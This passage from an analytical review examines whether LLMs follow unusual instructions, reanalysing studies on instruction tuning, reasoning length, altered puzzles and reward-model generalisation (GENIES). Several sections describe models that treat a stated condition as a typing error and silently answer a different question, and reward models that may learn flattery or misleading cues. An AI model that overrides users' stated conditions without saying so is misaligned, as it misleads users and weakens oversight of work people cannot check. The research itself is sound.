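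A model can also apply a redefinition and then drop it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, to read one word as if it were another, using 870 word pairs. For example, if "letter" means "mouse", the correct way to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ..." is "letter". On average, the redefinition raised the probability of the newly correct word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%.

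After the redefinition, inserting one ordinary sentence before the question, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", was enough to make the model prefer "mouse" again. The sentence had almost no effect on its own. This change may have some justification, because the sentence uses "mouse" in a way that the redefinition had replaced. Technical documents contain similar conflicts. A manual might define F = 2C + 30 on its first page and mention ordinary Fahrenheit in a later safety note, and a model that had been answering 110 for 40°C could return to 104.

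## Whether instruction tuning helps in unfamiliar technical domains

The coverage view predicts that tuned models will struggle in unfamiliar technical domains. But a low score there doesn't show that tuning was useless, because the untuned model might have scored even lower. To measure what tuning contributed, testers need to run the model before and after tuning on the same unfamiliar task, sampling responses and reading answers the same way both times. They also need a familiar task for comparison.

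Suppose a base model gets 60% of ordinary temperature conversions right and its tuned version gets 80%, while on the device manual's scale they get 40% and 45%. Tuning still helps on the new scale, but by 5 points instead of 20:

change in benefit = (tuned − base, unfamiliar task) − (tuned − base, familiar task)

The change here is −15 points, so most of the benefit of tuning has failed to carry over.

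### Clinical calculations before and after tuning

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. For the unfamiliar domain, they used MedCalc, a test of about 1,000 clinical calculations of 55 types, including dosages, dates and risk scores. They also used GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems.

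The models were scored by pass@20, which gives credit for a question if any of 20 attempts is right. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). A model that gives the same answer 20 times gains nothing from the extra attempts.

On MedCalc, with no worked example in the prompt, the base model outscored its instruction-tuned version in six of the eight pairs. For example, Llama 3 70B scored 51.67% before tuning and 44.89% after. In the other two pairs, the tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1 led by 4.8 and 2.8 points.

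The two largest gaps, of 23 and 33 points, are not credible. They belong to SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, two unrelated models whose base versions have identical scores in six of the seven MedCalc categories and differ by less than a point in the other. The most likely explanation is that one set of results was reported under both names. One of the two cases in which a tuned model leads is also doubtful, because in every category the base score for Qwen3-8B with no example is the same as the base score for Qwen3-0.6B with one example.

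The remaining gaps have a different problem, because Munjal and colleagues sampled base and tuned models differently. Each of a base model's 20 attempts began with a different likely first token, so the attempts could diverge. The tuned models ran at a temperature of 0.05, which raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the twentieth power. A token twice as likely as its rival then comes up about a million times as often, so a tuned model's 20 attempts would mostly be near copies of one another and amount to little more than one attempt at each question. The researchers left identical sampling for future work.

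The scores by category look like the result of extra guesses. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, scored 93% on diagnosis questions and 10% on dosages. The answer to a diagnosis question is usually a clinical score that is a small whole number, so 20 varied guesses will often include it, while a dosage is much harder to guess by chance. The tuned version of Kimi K2 scored higher than its base version on laboratory calculations (72% against 61%) but lower on diagnosis (68% against 97%).

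The table gives the scores of the five larger models, with the base version first in each cell.

| Model | MedCalc, no example | MedCalc, one example | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1 / 56.8 | 72.4 / 67.8 | 97.7 / 67.9 | 93.0 / 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1 / 60.2 | 79.1 / 76.2 | 97.7 / 67.0 | 96.2 / 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.7 / 44.9 | 61.6 / 42.5 | 90.8 / 58.2 | 95.4 / 91.5 |
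| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.0 / 65.8 | 79.0 / 74.8 | 96.6 / 69.9 | 97.1 / 95.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 76.2 / 70.1 | 89.4 / 74.8 | 98.9 / 67.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 |

Without examples, the base models' lead was much larger on school maths than on clinical calculations. Llama 3 70B's base model led by 32.7 points on school maths and 6.8 on clinical calculations, so the change in tuning's benefit is about +26 points. The change is positive for the other four models too. Tuning therefore looks less harmful in the unfamiliar domain than in the familiar one, the opposite of what Munjal and colleagues conclude. But the tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 95.8% of the school problems when the prompt included examples, so its score of 69.9% without them probably reflects the prompt or the way its answers were read more than its mathematical ability.

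With examples in the prompt, the benefit falls for all five models, by between 2.9 points (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 15.2 points (Llama 3 70B). This only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion, because scores on school maths were close to 100%, which left little room for a gap, and because extra attempts help more on harder questions.

Comparing only tuned models, with and without a request to think step by step, avoids the sampling problem. The request raised Kimi K2's score on MedCalc from 38% to 70% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 41% to 66%, so the tuned models evidently depended heavily on being told to reason. The base models' scores are identical to the last digit both ways, so the researchers probably ran them only once, and it is unclear whether the base models depended less on the request.

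### Altered maths problems and graders that disagree

Math-Perturb Hard changes problems from an established maths test so that they look much the same but the usual method no longer works. The tuned Kimi K2 scored 94.2% on Math-500, a set of ordinary problems, and 76.3% on the altered ones. Llama 3 70B fell from 59.8% to 22.2%.

Munjal and colleagues interpret these drops as a sign that tuned models rely on memorised patterns. But they report no base model results on the altered problems, so the drops can't be attributed to tuning. The altered problems may also be harder for any solver. The altered set has only 279 problems and the ordinary set has 500, so the two scores don't come from matched pairs of questions.

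The choice of grading program also affects the results. Both graders in the study compare a model's final expression with the correct one by fixed rules. On Math-500, the base version of Qwen3-14B led the tuned version by 10.8 points under one grader but by only 0.8 under the other, Math-Verify. For Qwen3-8B, the base version's 12.4-point lead disappeared under Math-Verify. Kimi K2's tuned version led by 0.4 points under one grader and trailed by 0.4 under the other.

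The researchers inspected some of the disagreements by hand. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model had typeset the fraction with a different command. Both graders rejected the letter C where the stored answer was "(C)" set as text. Hua and colleagues had found that a conventional program graded maths as well as a language-model judge did, but this is evidently not true of every program. On the altered problems, switching graders changed the tuned Qwen3-14B's score from 39.8% to 68.1%, a larger difference than most of the gaps between base and tuned models.

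Tuning helped some models even under Math-Verify, the more favourable grader. It raised Llama 3 3B's score on Math-500 from 33.6% to 64.2% and SmolLM 3B's from 70.2% to 81.8%, while the four largest models' scores changed by less than four points. But these are ordinary problems of a kind that developers train on heavily.

### Answers without commas

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, sampled base and tuned models in the same way. They wrote 40 requests on ordinary topics, asking for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical detail. The unfamiliar element was one of eight bans added to each request, for example on commas, colons, the word "the", or bullet points and other lists.

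Judges then saw the answers with and without the ban side by side, in random order, and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. The main judges were language models, and ten people with scientific or technical training rated 960 pairs. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings.

| Model | Change in thoroughness, base | Change in thoroughness, tuned | Pairs where the unrestricted answer won, base | Pairs where the unrestricted answer won, tuned |
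|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11% | −17.4% | 59% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | −25.9% | 55% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +7% | −48.1% | 45% | 99.7% |

The human ratings of the tuned models fell by similar amounts, ranging from 17.4% for Mistral to 46.9% for Qwen. On a sample of eight requests, the restricted answers also kept only about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. Some of that loss is ordinary variation, since a second unrestricted answer would also leave out some of the claims in the first.

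The contrast with base models is large for Qwen and modest for Mistral. It would mean less if the base models often ignored the bans, because an answer that still uses commas needn't lose any content. The base models' scores also had less room to fall. Under the bans, the tuned Llama averaged 6.6 out of 10 and the tuned Mistral 6.8, while their base versions averaged 6.4 and 6.0 without a ban. Ratings from different pairs aren't strictly comparable, but two of the three tuned models still seem to have given fuller answers under a ban than their base versions gave without one.

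Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think tuning taught the models a few templates for good answers. If an instruction bans something the template needs, the model has no other way to produce a thorough answer and writes a short one. This is a version of the habit view, except that the model follows the instruction and does the task worse, as in the SustainScore experiments.

To test this explanation, they had the models answer freely and then rewrite the answer under the ban. Llama kept 49% of its usual length when it answered directly under the ban and 96% when it rewrote. The figures were 52% and 91% for Mistral, and 13% and 59% for Qwen. Llama and Mistral can therefore write long answers under these bans. But the rewriting prompt included a full draft and an instruction to stay comprehensive, and the direct prompt had neither. Adding a request for a thorough answer to the direct prompt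 would show whether the models lacked a plan or had interpreted the ban as a request for brevity.

They also trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the length of the answer from the model's internal state just before it starts writing. They measured its success by:

R² = 1 − (squared prediction errors ÷ squared differences from the average length)

An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and a negative R² is worse than always guessing the average. R² was between 0.51 and 0.94 in five tuned models and negative in the base models. It was higher in the models that lost more under the bans.

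The probe result adds little support for the template explanation. Two thirds of the prompts in the probe's data contained a ban, and tuned models write shorter answers to those prompts. A probe could therefore predict answer length fairly well just by detecting the ban, and it would do best in the models that shorten their answers most. The base models' answers changed little under the bans, so detecting a ban would not help predict their length.

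Banning bullet points did the least harm in all three tuned models, with a loss of only 2.8% for Mistral, even though bullet points are the most visible part of a chatbot's usual layout. Banning the word "the" caused losses of between 20% and 51%. If there is a template, then, it can't be mainly a matter of layout. The best evidence for a template comes from a separate test in which the models had to skip their opening pleasantry, such as "Certainly!" Qwen's answers shrank from 448 words to 113 on average, although the opening adds nothing to the content. But people who ask an assistant to skip the preamble often want a short answer.

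The measured drop in quality also depends on the judging method. When GPT-4o-mini rated Llama's answers one at a time, the bans lowered quality by 3.5%, compared with 23.4% when it rated them in pairs. The researchers conclude that single ratings miss most of the damage. But paired ratings might exaggerate it, because a short answer looks worse next to a long one. The human raters also saw pairs, so their ratings could be exaggerated in the same way.

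### A score of exactly zero on maintenance questions

Companies often train an instruction-tuned model further on documents from their own field. Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial-Instruction*, turned 906 Panasonic technical documents into multiple-choice questions and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on them. Its accuracy on new questions of this kind rose from 28.5% to 42.0% when another Qwen model wrote the questions, and from 40.9% to 56.4% when Claude Opus 4.6 did. The starting accuracies differ because each set of questions had its own test.

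Bakhtiari and colleagues then tested the models on a benchmark from *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which is built from international standards documents. It asks, for example, which sensor can reveal a blocked fuel filter in an engine. Human experts averaged only about 60%. Training on questions written by Claude raised accuracy from 34% to 49.6%, while training on questions written by Qwen lowered it to 27%. The improvement isn't clean evidence of transfer, because they had used questions from this benchmark as patterns for their training questions.

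FailureSensorIQ also includes a reworded version of its 2,667 single-answer questions that requires the same knowledge. On this version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 0% both before and after the extra training, whichever training set the researchers used. They attribute this to a basic brittleness in the Qwen model that new knowledge doesn't fix.

Confusion over the rewording doesn't explain a score of exactly zero, because a confused model should still get some questions right by luck. The questions have between two and five options, so a model that picked at random would answer about 734 correctly, or 27.5%. None of the roughly two dozen models that Constantinides and colleagues tested scored below 11%, and Qwen2.5-7B, an older related model, scored 28%.

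The labels are a more likely cause of the zero scores. The altered version rewords the questions, shuffles the options and changes their labels from A, B, C to P, Q, R. Bakhtiari and colleagues used the labels A to E in their training questions, and extracted each model's answer by searching its output for a block of JSON. Models that answered "B" where the key had "Q" would score zero however much they knew, because they were following a habit instead of the prompt, as with the old move names in Sokoban. It would be a scoring fault if the models answered "Q" and the program failed to read it. Training on A to E can't be the whole cause, since the model also scored zero before that training.

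A third model, RAG-Instruct-Llama3-8B, was trained to use retrieved documents. It scored 33% on the altered questions, so the answer key worked for at least one model. (The paper's conclusion that every model failed completely contradicts its table.) But the same model scored only 0.7% on Qwen's Panasonic questions, which is also suspiciously low for multiple choice. Both results suggest that the program couldn't match some models' answers to some sets of labels. Someone could check by reading the raw outputs, or by translating the labels and rescoring the answers.

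Rewording may matter less on this benchmark than Constantinides and colleagues assume. They also tested a simpler version, with new labels and shuffled options but the original wording. OpenAI's o1 lost 12.0 points on this version and 10.7 on the one with rewording. Llama 4 Scout lost 21.6 points without rewording and 24.6 with it. GPT-4.1 followed the expected pattern, losing 1.7 points without rewording and 7.7 with it. Much of o1's loss came from choosing extra wrong options, which it did on 11.2% of the original questions and 23.6% of the altered ones. The prompt did not state how many options were correct.

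*Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows* (2025) reports that accuracy is stable across the original and altered questions when software gives the model a structured prompt. This result also suggests that much of the difficulty comes from how the model receives the options and returns its choice.

General tuning data did not help with these questions either. The accuracy of Flan-T5, an older tuned model, on them fell from 36% to 29%, close to guessing, after Constantinides and colleagues trained it on 113,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia. The coverage view predicts that such training won't help, but doesn't explain why accuracy fell.

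### Decisions in a required format

Instruction tuning helps most clearly when the task includes a strict procedure for answering. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave models the facts of loan applications, emergency-room cases and grade appeals, along with the rules for deciding them. In one case, the rules required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672. The model had to return JSON that stated its decision, the rules it had applied, and the facts it had used or ignored. A base model failed to follow this procedure in 68.3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for tuned models.

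That gap is far larger than any credible one in the clinical test, and in the opposite direction. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A base model may reach the right decision but then keep writing, or state it in a sentence instead of JSON, and either counts as a failure under the protocol. Munjal and colleagues avoided this by using a small model to extract the answer from the base model's output. Users who need to pass the output to another program would have to do the same.

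The eight tuned models also applied the rules fairly consistently. Adding an applicant's emotional story, which the rules said to disregard, changed the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points compared with a neutral passage of similar length. When Chun and Elkins changed a decisive fact, such as by raising the credit score to 700, the models gave the correct new decision 82.2% of the time. Most of the errors came from two grade appeals that depended on how to judge documents. The financial and medical cases mostly had success rates of 97% or more.

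These rules follow real lending and triage guidelines, so they don't test whether a tuned model would apply an unfamiliar rule like the device manual's. The comparison also puts the base model at a disadvantage, because the prompt has no worked cases to show it the required format. Most base models in the clinical test improved when given an example to copy.

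## Whether larger models and longer reasoning help

A larger model has usually learned the ordinary Fahrenheit formula more firmly than a small one, but it is also better at reading a manual that gives a different formula. Greater size could therefore push its answer for 40°C towards the ordinary 104 or the manual's 110. In the 2023 test with swapped Python names, larger models in several families preferred the wrong code more strongly. Longer reasoning could also help or hurt, since it gives a model room to apply the stated rule or to conclude that the rule must be a mistake.

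### Five sizes of the same model

Farajidizaji and Raina gave their conflicting instructions (choose a wrong option, name the opposite sentiment, return twice the answer) to five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The failure rate is again based only on the questions a model solves under the usual instruction. It is the share of those questions to which the model gives the same answer under the conflicting instruction.

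Suppose a model solves eight of ten sums but, when it should double the results, repeats the original answer for two of those eight. Its failure rate is 2 ÷ 8 = 25%. A weaker model solves only two of the ten and repeats both answers, so its failure rate is 100%. Dividing by all ten sums would give both models a rate of 20% and hide that the weaker one doubled none of the results it had solved.

The table gives failure rates in per cent, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

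| Parameters | Reading comprehension (RACE-Middle) | Film reviews | Financial news | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 94.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 17.7 |

On RACE-Middle, the failure rate fell from 95.72% in the smallest model to 4.15% in the largest. Picking one of the four options at random would fail 25% of the time, so the 9-billion-parameter model did no better than chance at avoiding the right answer. The 27-billion-parameter model must have used its knowledge of the right answer to avoid it. This counts against the idea that more training only strengthens a habit.

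The improvement was uneven. On both sentiment sets in the table, the 9-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one. On financial news, its results had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so it must have followed some wordings and mostly ignored others. Mid-sized models seem able to follow the instruction but very sensitive to its wording.

MultiArith is the main exception at the top of the range. Of its 180 problems, the 9-billion-parameter model solved about 141, but for about seven of those it repeated the original answer instead of doubling it. The largest model solved about 175 and repeated the original answer for about 31. This may be specific to one small dataset, since the standard deviation across wordings was nearly nine points and the largest model's failure rates on the other two arithmetic sets were 5.6% and 1.4%. The models also had to solve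 each problem and double the result without written working, because the researchers switched off thinking and the prompt asked for only the final answer. The study therefore tests the effect of size only without long reasoning and within one family of models.

### Altered problems that look like famous ones

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested whether reasoning models follow an unusual condition in a familiar problem. Their test, ReasoningTrap, has 164 items: 34 from the US mathematics competition AIME, 50 from the hardest level of Math-500, and 80 variations on ten classic puzzles. For the maths items, GPT-4o-mini proposed five changes to each of 220 problems, and o4-mini and a human reviewer rejected all but 84.

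One puzzle resembles the rabbit problem behind the Fibonacci sequence, except that the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model read this as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growth. When another prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Jang and colleagues wanted to separate ignoring a condition from failing to understand it. They had GPT-4o-mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and decide whether any part resembled the reference solution. If it did, they counted the model as having understood the condition:

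score = (correct responses that understood the condition) ÷ (all responses that understood the condition)

They sampled 16 responses per question. The table gives the scores without and with long reasoning.

| Model | Altered AIME | Altered Math-500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct / QwQ-32B | 59.1 / 49.2 | 56.0 / 47.6 | 40.9 / 39.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.1 / 33.3 | 50.5 / 34.6 | 74.3 / 38.3 |
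| Qwen3-235B | 46.2 / 24.1 | 55.5 / 27.5 | 74.2 / 38.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.7 / 49.1 | 60.7 / 48.6 | 66.2 / 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6 / 50.5 | 56.6 / 56.4 | 70.1 / 69.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.8 / 57.0 | 41.5 / 40.4 | 80.0 / 65.9 |

Long reasoning lowered every score in the table, but by very different amounts. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 59.12 ± 7.81 on the altered AIME items and QwQ-32B scored 49.21 ± 6.79, so the error ranges overlap. The evidence from Qwen3-235B is stronger, because the same model was tested with its thinking mode off and on, and the error ranges don't overlap on any of the three sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed on two of the three. The scores in the "without" column still involve some reasoning, since every prompt asked the model to reason step by step.

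The measure of understanding may favour models that write less. A short response can fit its whole solution into 15 paragraphs, so one that resembles the reference solution in those paragraphs is likely to be correct. A long response may mention the right approach early and then drop it. On the puzzles, QwQ-32B had higher plain accuracy than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (38.4% against 30.2%), and the order reversed only when the researchers left out responses that hadn't understood the condition. The choice of measure matters little for Qwen3-235B, since its plain accuracy on the altered AIME items fell from 42.7% to 20.8%.

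Some of the answer keys are also wrong. The paper prints six sample maths items, and three have faults:

- One asks which values of x satisfy (x² + 2x + 1) ÷ (x² − 1) = 2. The key accepts −1 as well as 3, but −1 makes the divisor zero.
- Another uses each number from 1 to 9 once and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def) ÷ (ghi), where a to f are consecutive integers. The key gives 1/36, but (2×3×5 − 1×4×6) ÷ (7×8×9) is 1/84.
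- A third asks for the least value of a sum in which one term can come as close to 1 as you like without reaching it, so no least value exists.

A careful model would lose marks on the first two. But Qwen3-235B lost even more on the puzzles, which have much simpler answers, so faulty answer keys can't explain the whole effect.

Jang and colleagues sort the failures into three patterns. In interpretation overload, the model switches between several readings of a plain condition. In input distrust, it treats the condition as a typing or translation error and ignores it. In partial instruction attention, it follows only part of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent part.

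They also compared each paragraph of a response with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy hardly changed until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution than to the altered one, then dropped sharply. In wrong responses, this share grew as the reasoning went on. A response that ends up solving the original problem will naturally resemble its solution, so the comparison describes these failures but does little to explain them.

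The amount of reasoning isn't the only cause. Cutting off Qwen3-32B's thinking after 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered AIME items from 33.3 to 53.7, but lowered its score on the original problems from 75.4 to 31.1. More reasoning helped o4-mini, whose score on the altered Math-500 items rose from 39.1 at low effort to 53.5 at high effort.

### Thinking models on reversed conventions

By contrast, Qwen3-235B scored higher with thinking on the English questions of *Inverse IFEval*, the test that reverses annotators' conventions (54.22, against 40.28 without). But it scored much lower with thinking on question correction (5.93, against 34.81 without), where a multiple-choice question has no correct option and the model should point this out.

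The pattern holds for a smaller Qwen3 model and for the Chinese questions. Each cell gives the score without thinking and then with it.

| Type of question | 235B, English | 235B, Chinese | 30B, English | 30B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight types | 40.3 / 54.2 | 43.3 / 70.6 | 30.4 / 49.2 | 31.4 / 61.6 |
| Deliberate wrong answers | 21.9 / 58.4 | 20.4 / 94.6 | 14.3 / 57.4 | 6.5 / 93.2 |
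| Deliberate typing errors | 35.7 / 56.6 | 25.6 / 71.3 | 14.0 / 47.3 | 8.5 / 61.2 |
| Puzzles that resemble classics | 46.8 / 40.3 | 57.6 / 63.2 | 38.1 / 47.6 | 49.8 / 60.2 |
| No correct option | 34.8 / 5.9 | 45.2 / 17.0 | 27.0 / 11.1 | 34.1 / 17.8 |

Thinking helped most when the model had to give wrong answers deliberately. In one such task, it must answer exactly five of ten easy questions correctly. This requires keeping count, which a model can do much more easily before it starts to answer. The losses on questions with no correct option are based on only 45 questions in each language, but they appear in all four comparisons.

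The table in *Inverse IFEval* lists "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions as separate models, so these scores probably don't come from one model with its thinking switched on and off, as the Qwen3 results on ReasoningTrap do. Other differences in the versions' training could account for part of the gap.

### Why both results could be true

Long reasoning may help a model carry out an instruction it accepts, but hurt when the instruction looks like a mistake. In that case, the model has time to work out what the user probably meant, and it answers that version of the question without mentioning the change. On ReasoningTrap the odd condition was deliberate, so models that changed it got the wrong answer. A question with no correct option really is faulty, but the benchmark that uses such questions rewards pointing out the fault, and a model that picks the nearest option has again changed the question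 without saying so. Neither study tested this interpretation directly.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of responses from thinking models, against 3–15% for comparable models without thinking training. The thinking models also tested hypotheses more often, in 22–52% of responses against 4–18%. A model that readily corrects itself may also readily correct the user, though the study doesn't show this.

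Jang and colleagues came close to a direct test when they added hints to Qwen3-32B's prompts, stating that the problem had no typing errors and that the model must follow the instructions. With thinking on, the best of three versions raised the model's score from 33.3 to 45.3 on the altered AIME items and from 34.6 to 46.9 on the Math-500 items. With thinking off and no hint, the model had scored 45.1 and 50.5, so the hint closed all of the gap on AIME and most of it on Math-500. The researchers still stress that the model kept returning to familiar patterns. They didn't try the hints with thinking off, where the improvement might have been just as large.

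The results for the puzzles in *Inverse IFEval* are harder to reconcile with the other findings. These puzzles resemble the ones in ReasoningTrap, yet thinking raised the scores in three of four comparisons. Asking how far two people ran on a 400-metre path is odd but makes sense, whereas permanently infertile rabbits in a breeding puzzle look like an error. That could explain why the results differ, but it is a post hoc explanation.

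A cleaner test could use the device manual's F = 2C + 30 in three versions of the prompt: the rule alone, the rule with a note that the scale deliberately differs from Fahrenheit, and the rule with a request to report any suspected mistake before answering. The same model would answer each version with thinking on and off. If the errors come from the model trying to repair the rule, thinking should cause more errors mainly when the prompt gives only the rule, and the model should report more suspected mistakes with thinking on when asked for them. If thinking instead makes the model more likely to fall back on the familiar formula, the note should help equally in both modes.

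### Constraints on the answer to a maths problem

Few readers would take an instruction such as "use no commas" for a mistake, so repair can't explain failures to follow it. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests instructions of this kind with MathIF, a set of 420 maths problems, from primary-school to competition level, with added constraints. The 15 constraints cover length, language and keywords, format, and how the response begins or ends. A third of the problems have one constraint, a third two, and a third three. A response passes only if a program finds that it meets all of its problem's constraints, whether or not the maths is right.

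Qwen3-14B did best of the 23 models, all of them open, and passed 50.71% of the problems. Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-32B passed 43.81%, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 passed 44.05%, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output passed 41.43%. With 420 problems, each figure has a margin of error of nearly five points, so only the larger differences are meaningful.

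In the three models that Fu and colleagues examined most closely, responses with longer reasoning met fewer constraints. Harder problems probably explain some of this, because they call for longer reasoning and the models also met fewer constraints on them. To change the length directly, the researchers added the word "Wait" when a small reasoning model was about to stop reasoning. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints it met. But "Wait" also suggests that something is wrong with the model's answer, so the experiment changed more than the length.

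The same small model passed 17.14% of the problems before further training with reinforcement learning, 19.05% after training with responses limited to 1,000 tokens, and 14.29% after training with a limit of 8,000. The drop from 17.14% to 14.29% is about 12 problems, which is weak evidence for an effect of length.

Training for reasoning had a larger effect on one model. Qwen2.5-7B passed 15.95% of the problems before this training. After supervised training on 18,000 worked solutions from QwQ-32B, it passed 7.86%, while its average score on maths tests rose from 13.6 to 23.1. With reinforcement learning alone, it passed 10.48%. An extra reward of 0.1 for using the markers around its reasoning raised this to 14.52%. The main reward depended only on the maths answer, so it gave the model no incentive to keep following constraints. The coverage view would predict this loss. The changes were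 much smaller in the other three models, which had passed only about 10% before training.

Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the constraint and the final answer. They tested this by repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then passed 59.29% of the problems instead of 43.81%, but its maths accuracy fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's accuracy fell from 51.90% to 30.00%. Repeating a constraint also emphasises it, so the gain doesn't prove that distance was the problem. The drop in accuracy resembles the SustainScore results, in which constraints that a model's earlier solution had already met still made it fail.

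### Thinking on and off in 2026

MathIF mostly compared different models, or the same model before and after training. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) changed only the thinking mode and scored only the final answer. On IFEval, five Qwen3 models lost between 0.55 and 3.52 percentage points with thinking switched on. The smallest loss, for Qwen3-14B, was three prompts out of 541. Of four Tencent Hunyuan models, three gained between 1.48 and 3.33 points and one stayed level.

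These totals are small because gains and losses largely offset each other. In the Qwen3 models, between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Some of those changes would probably happen with any disturbance, because models often pass an IFEval prompt on one attempt and fail it on another. The study did not control for this, for example by comparing two harmless rewordings in the same mode.

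The type of constraint seems to matter more. With thinking on, Qwen3 did 5.3 points better on constraints that required planning, such as counting or coordinating parts of the answer, but 8.5 points worse on those that required exact form, where one stray character can fail the response. Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, so that contrast partly reflects the sorting. The Hunyuan results are better evidence because they weren't used to sort the constraints. All four Hunyuan models improved on planning, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and got worse on exact form, by 5.3 to 9.6.

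Longer answers explain much of the loss on exact form, since they give the model more chances to make a mistake. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. These pairs leave out the cases where thinking changed the answer's length most, so it is uncertain how much of the loss is due to length.

The Qwen3 models also seemed to write about planning constraints in their reasoning and then often fail to apply them. A separate model scored how relevant the reasoning was to each constraint, and for planning constraints these scores had almost no correlation with whether the answer met them (0.02).

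Results on newer models are mixed too. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as checking for palindromes. Thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on some of these tasks and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B, which already solved most of them.

Neither study includes altered versions of famous problems, where ReasoningTrap found its largest losses. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 riddles altered to remove the trick. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed.

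The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while 100 people scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from inventing a trick. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to fail the altered version, as the habit view predicts. The question "How is this possible?" may have encouraged some of these answers, since it implies there is something to explain. However, the people read the same wording.

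Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used a thinking mode, so long reasoning isn't necessary for this kind of failure. However, they turned thinking off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models at their default settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest. Running the same 30 pairs with thinking on would show whether reasoning helps current models notice that the trick has been removed or leads them to reintroduce it.

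## Whether judging instruction-following on easy tasks carries over to hard ones

Anyone with a calculator can check whether a response converted 40°C by the device manual's formula. Far fewer people could check a long control program against the same manual, and an expert might need days. When neither people nor a checking program can grade the responses, developers often rely on a reward model, which scores each response. They train it on comparisons that people can make reliably and hope it applies the same standard to responses that people can't grade.

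A reward model can fit the same comparisons by learning different standards, as an assistant can in its own training. If it learned to give higher scores to familiar answers instead of ones that follow instructions, it would score 104 above 110 on the device manual, and training on its scores would reward an assistant for ignoring the manual.

### How GENIES pairs a training set with a test set

Nobody can measure a reward model's accuracy on tasks that nobody can grade. As a stand-in, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models on one set of instructions and tested them on a different set whose right answers they knew. They built 69 such pairs of sets, or distribution shifts, in eight categories.

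Six categories make the test very different from the training by changing the skill (from programming to US history, for example), the difficulty, the quality of the responses, the setting in which a skill is used, the language or encoding, or the resemblance to internet text. The remaining two test for particular mistakes. One tests for unwanted human-like traits, such as flattery or common errors of logic. The other tests for reliance on misleading cues, for instance by training on pairs in which the better response is always shorter and testing on pairs in which it is always longer.

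The reward models were versions of LLaMA, a family of models from 2023, with up to 30 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the last layer with one that outputs a single score, and compared two responses to the same instruction:

probability that A is better = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 88%.

To separate misgeneralisation from inability, they also trained models on examples like those in the test, and called the best accuracy they reached the model's capability. Their two measures are:

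elicitation = accuracy after the original training ÷ capability

differential elicitation = (accuracy after the original training − baseline accuracy) ÷ capability

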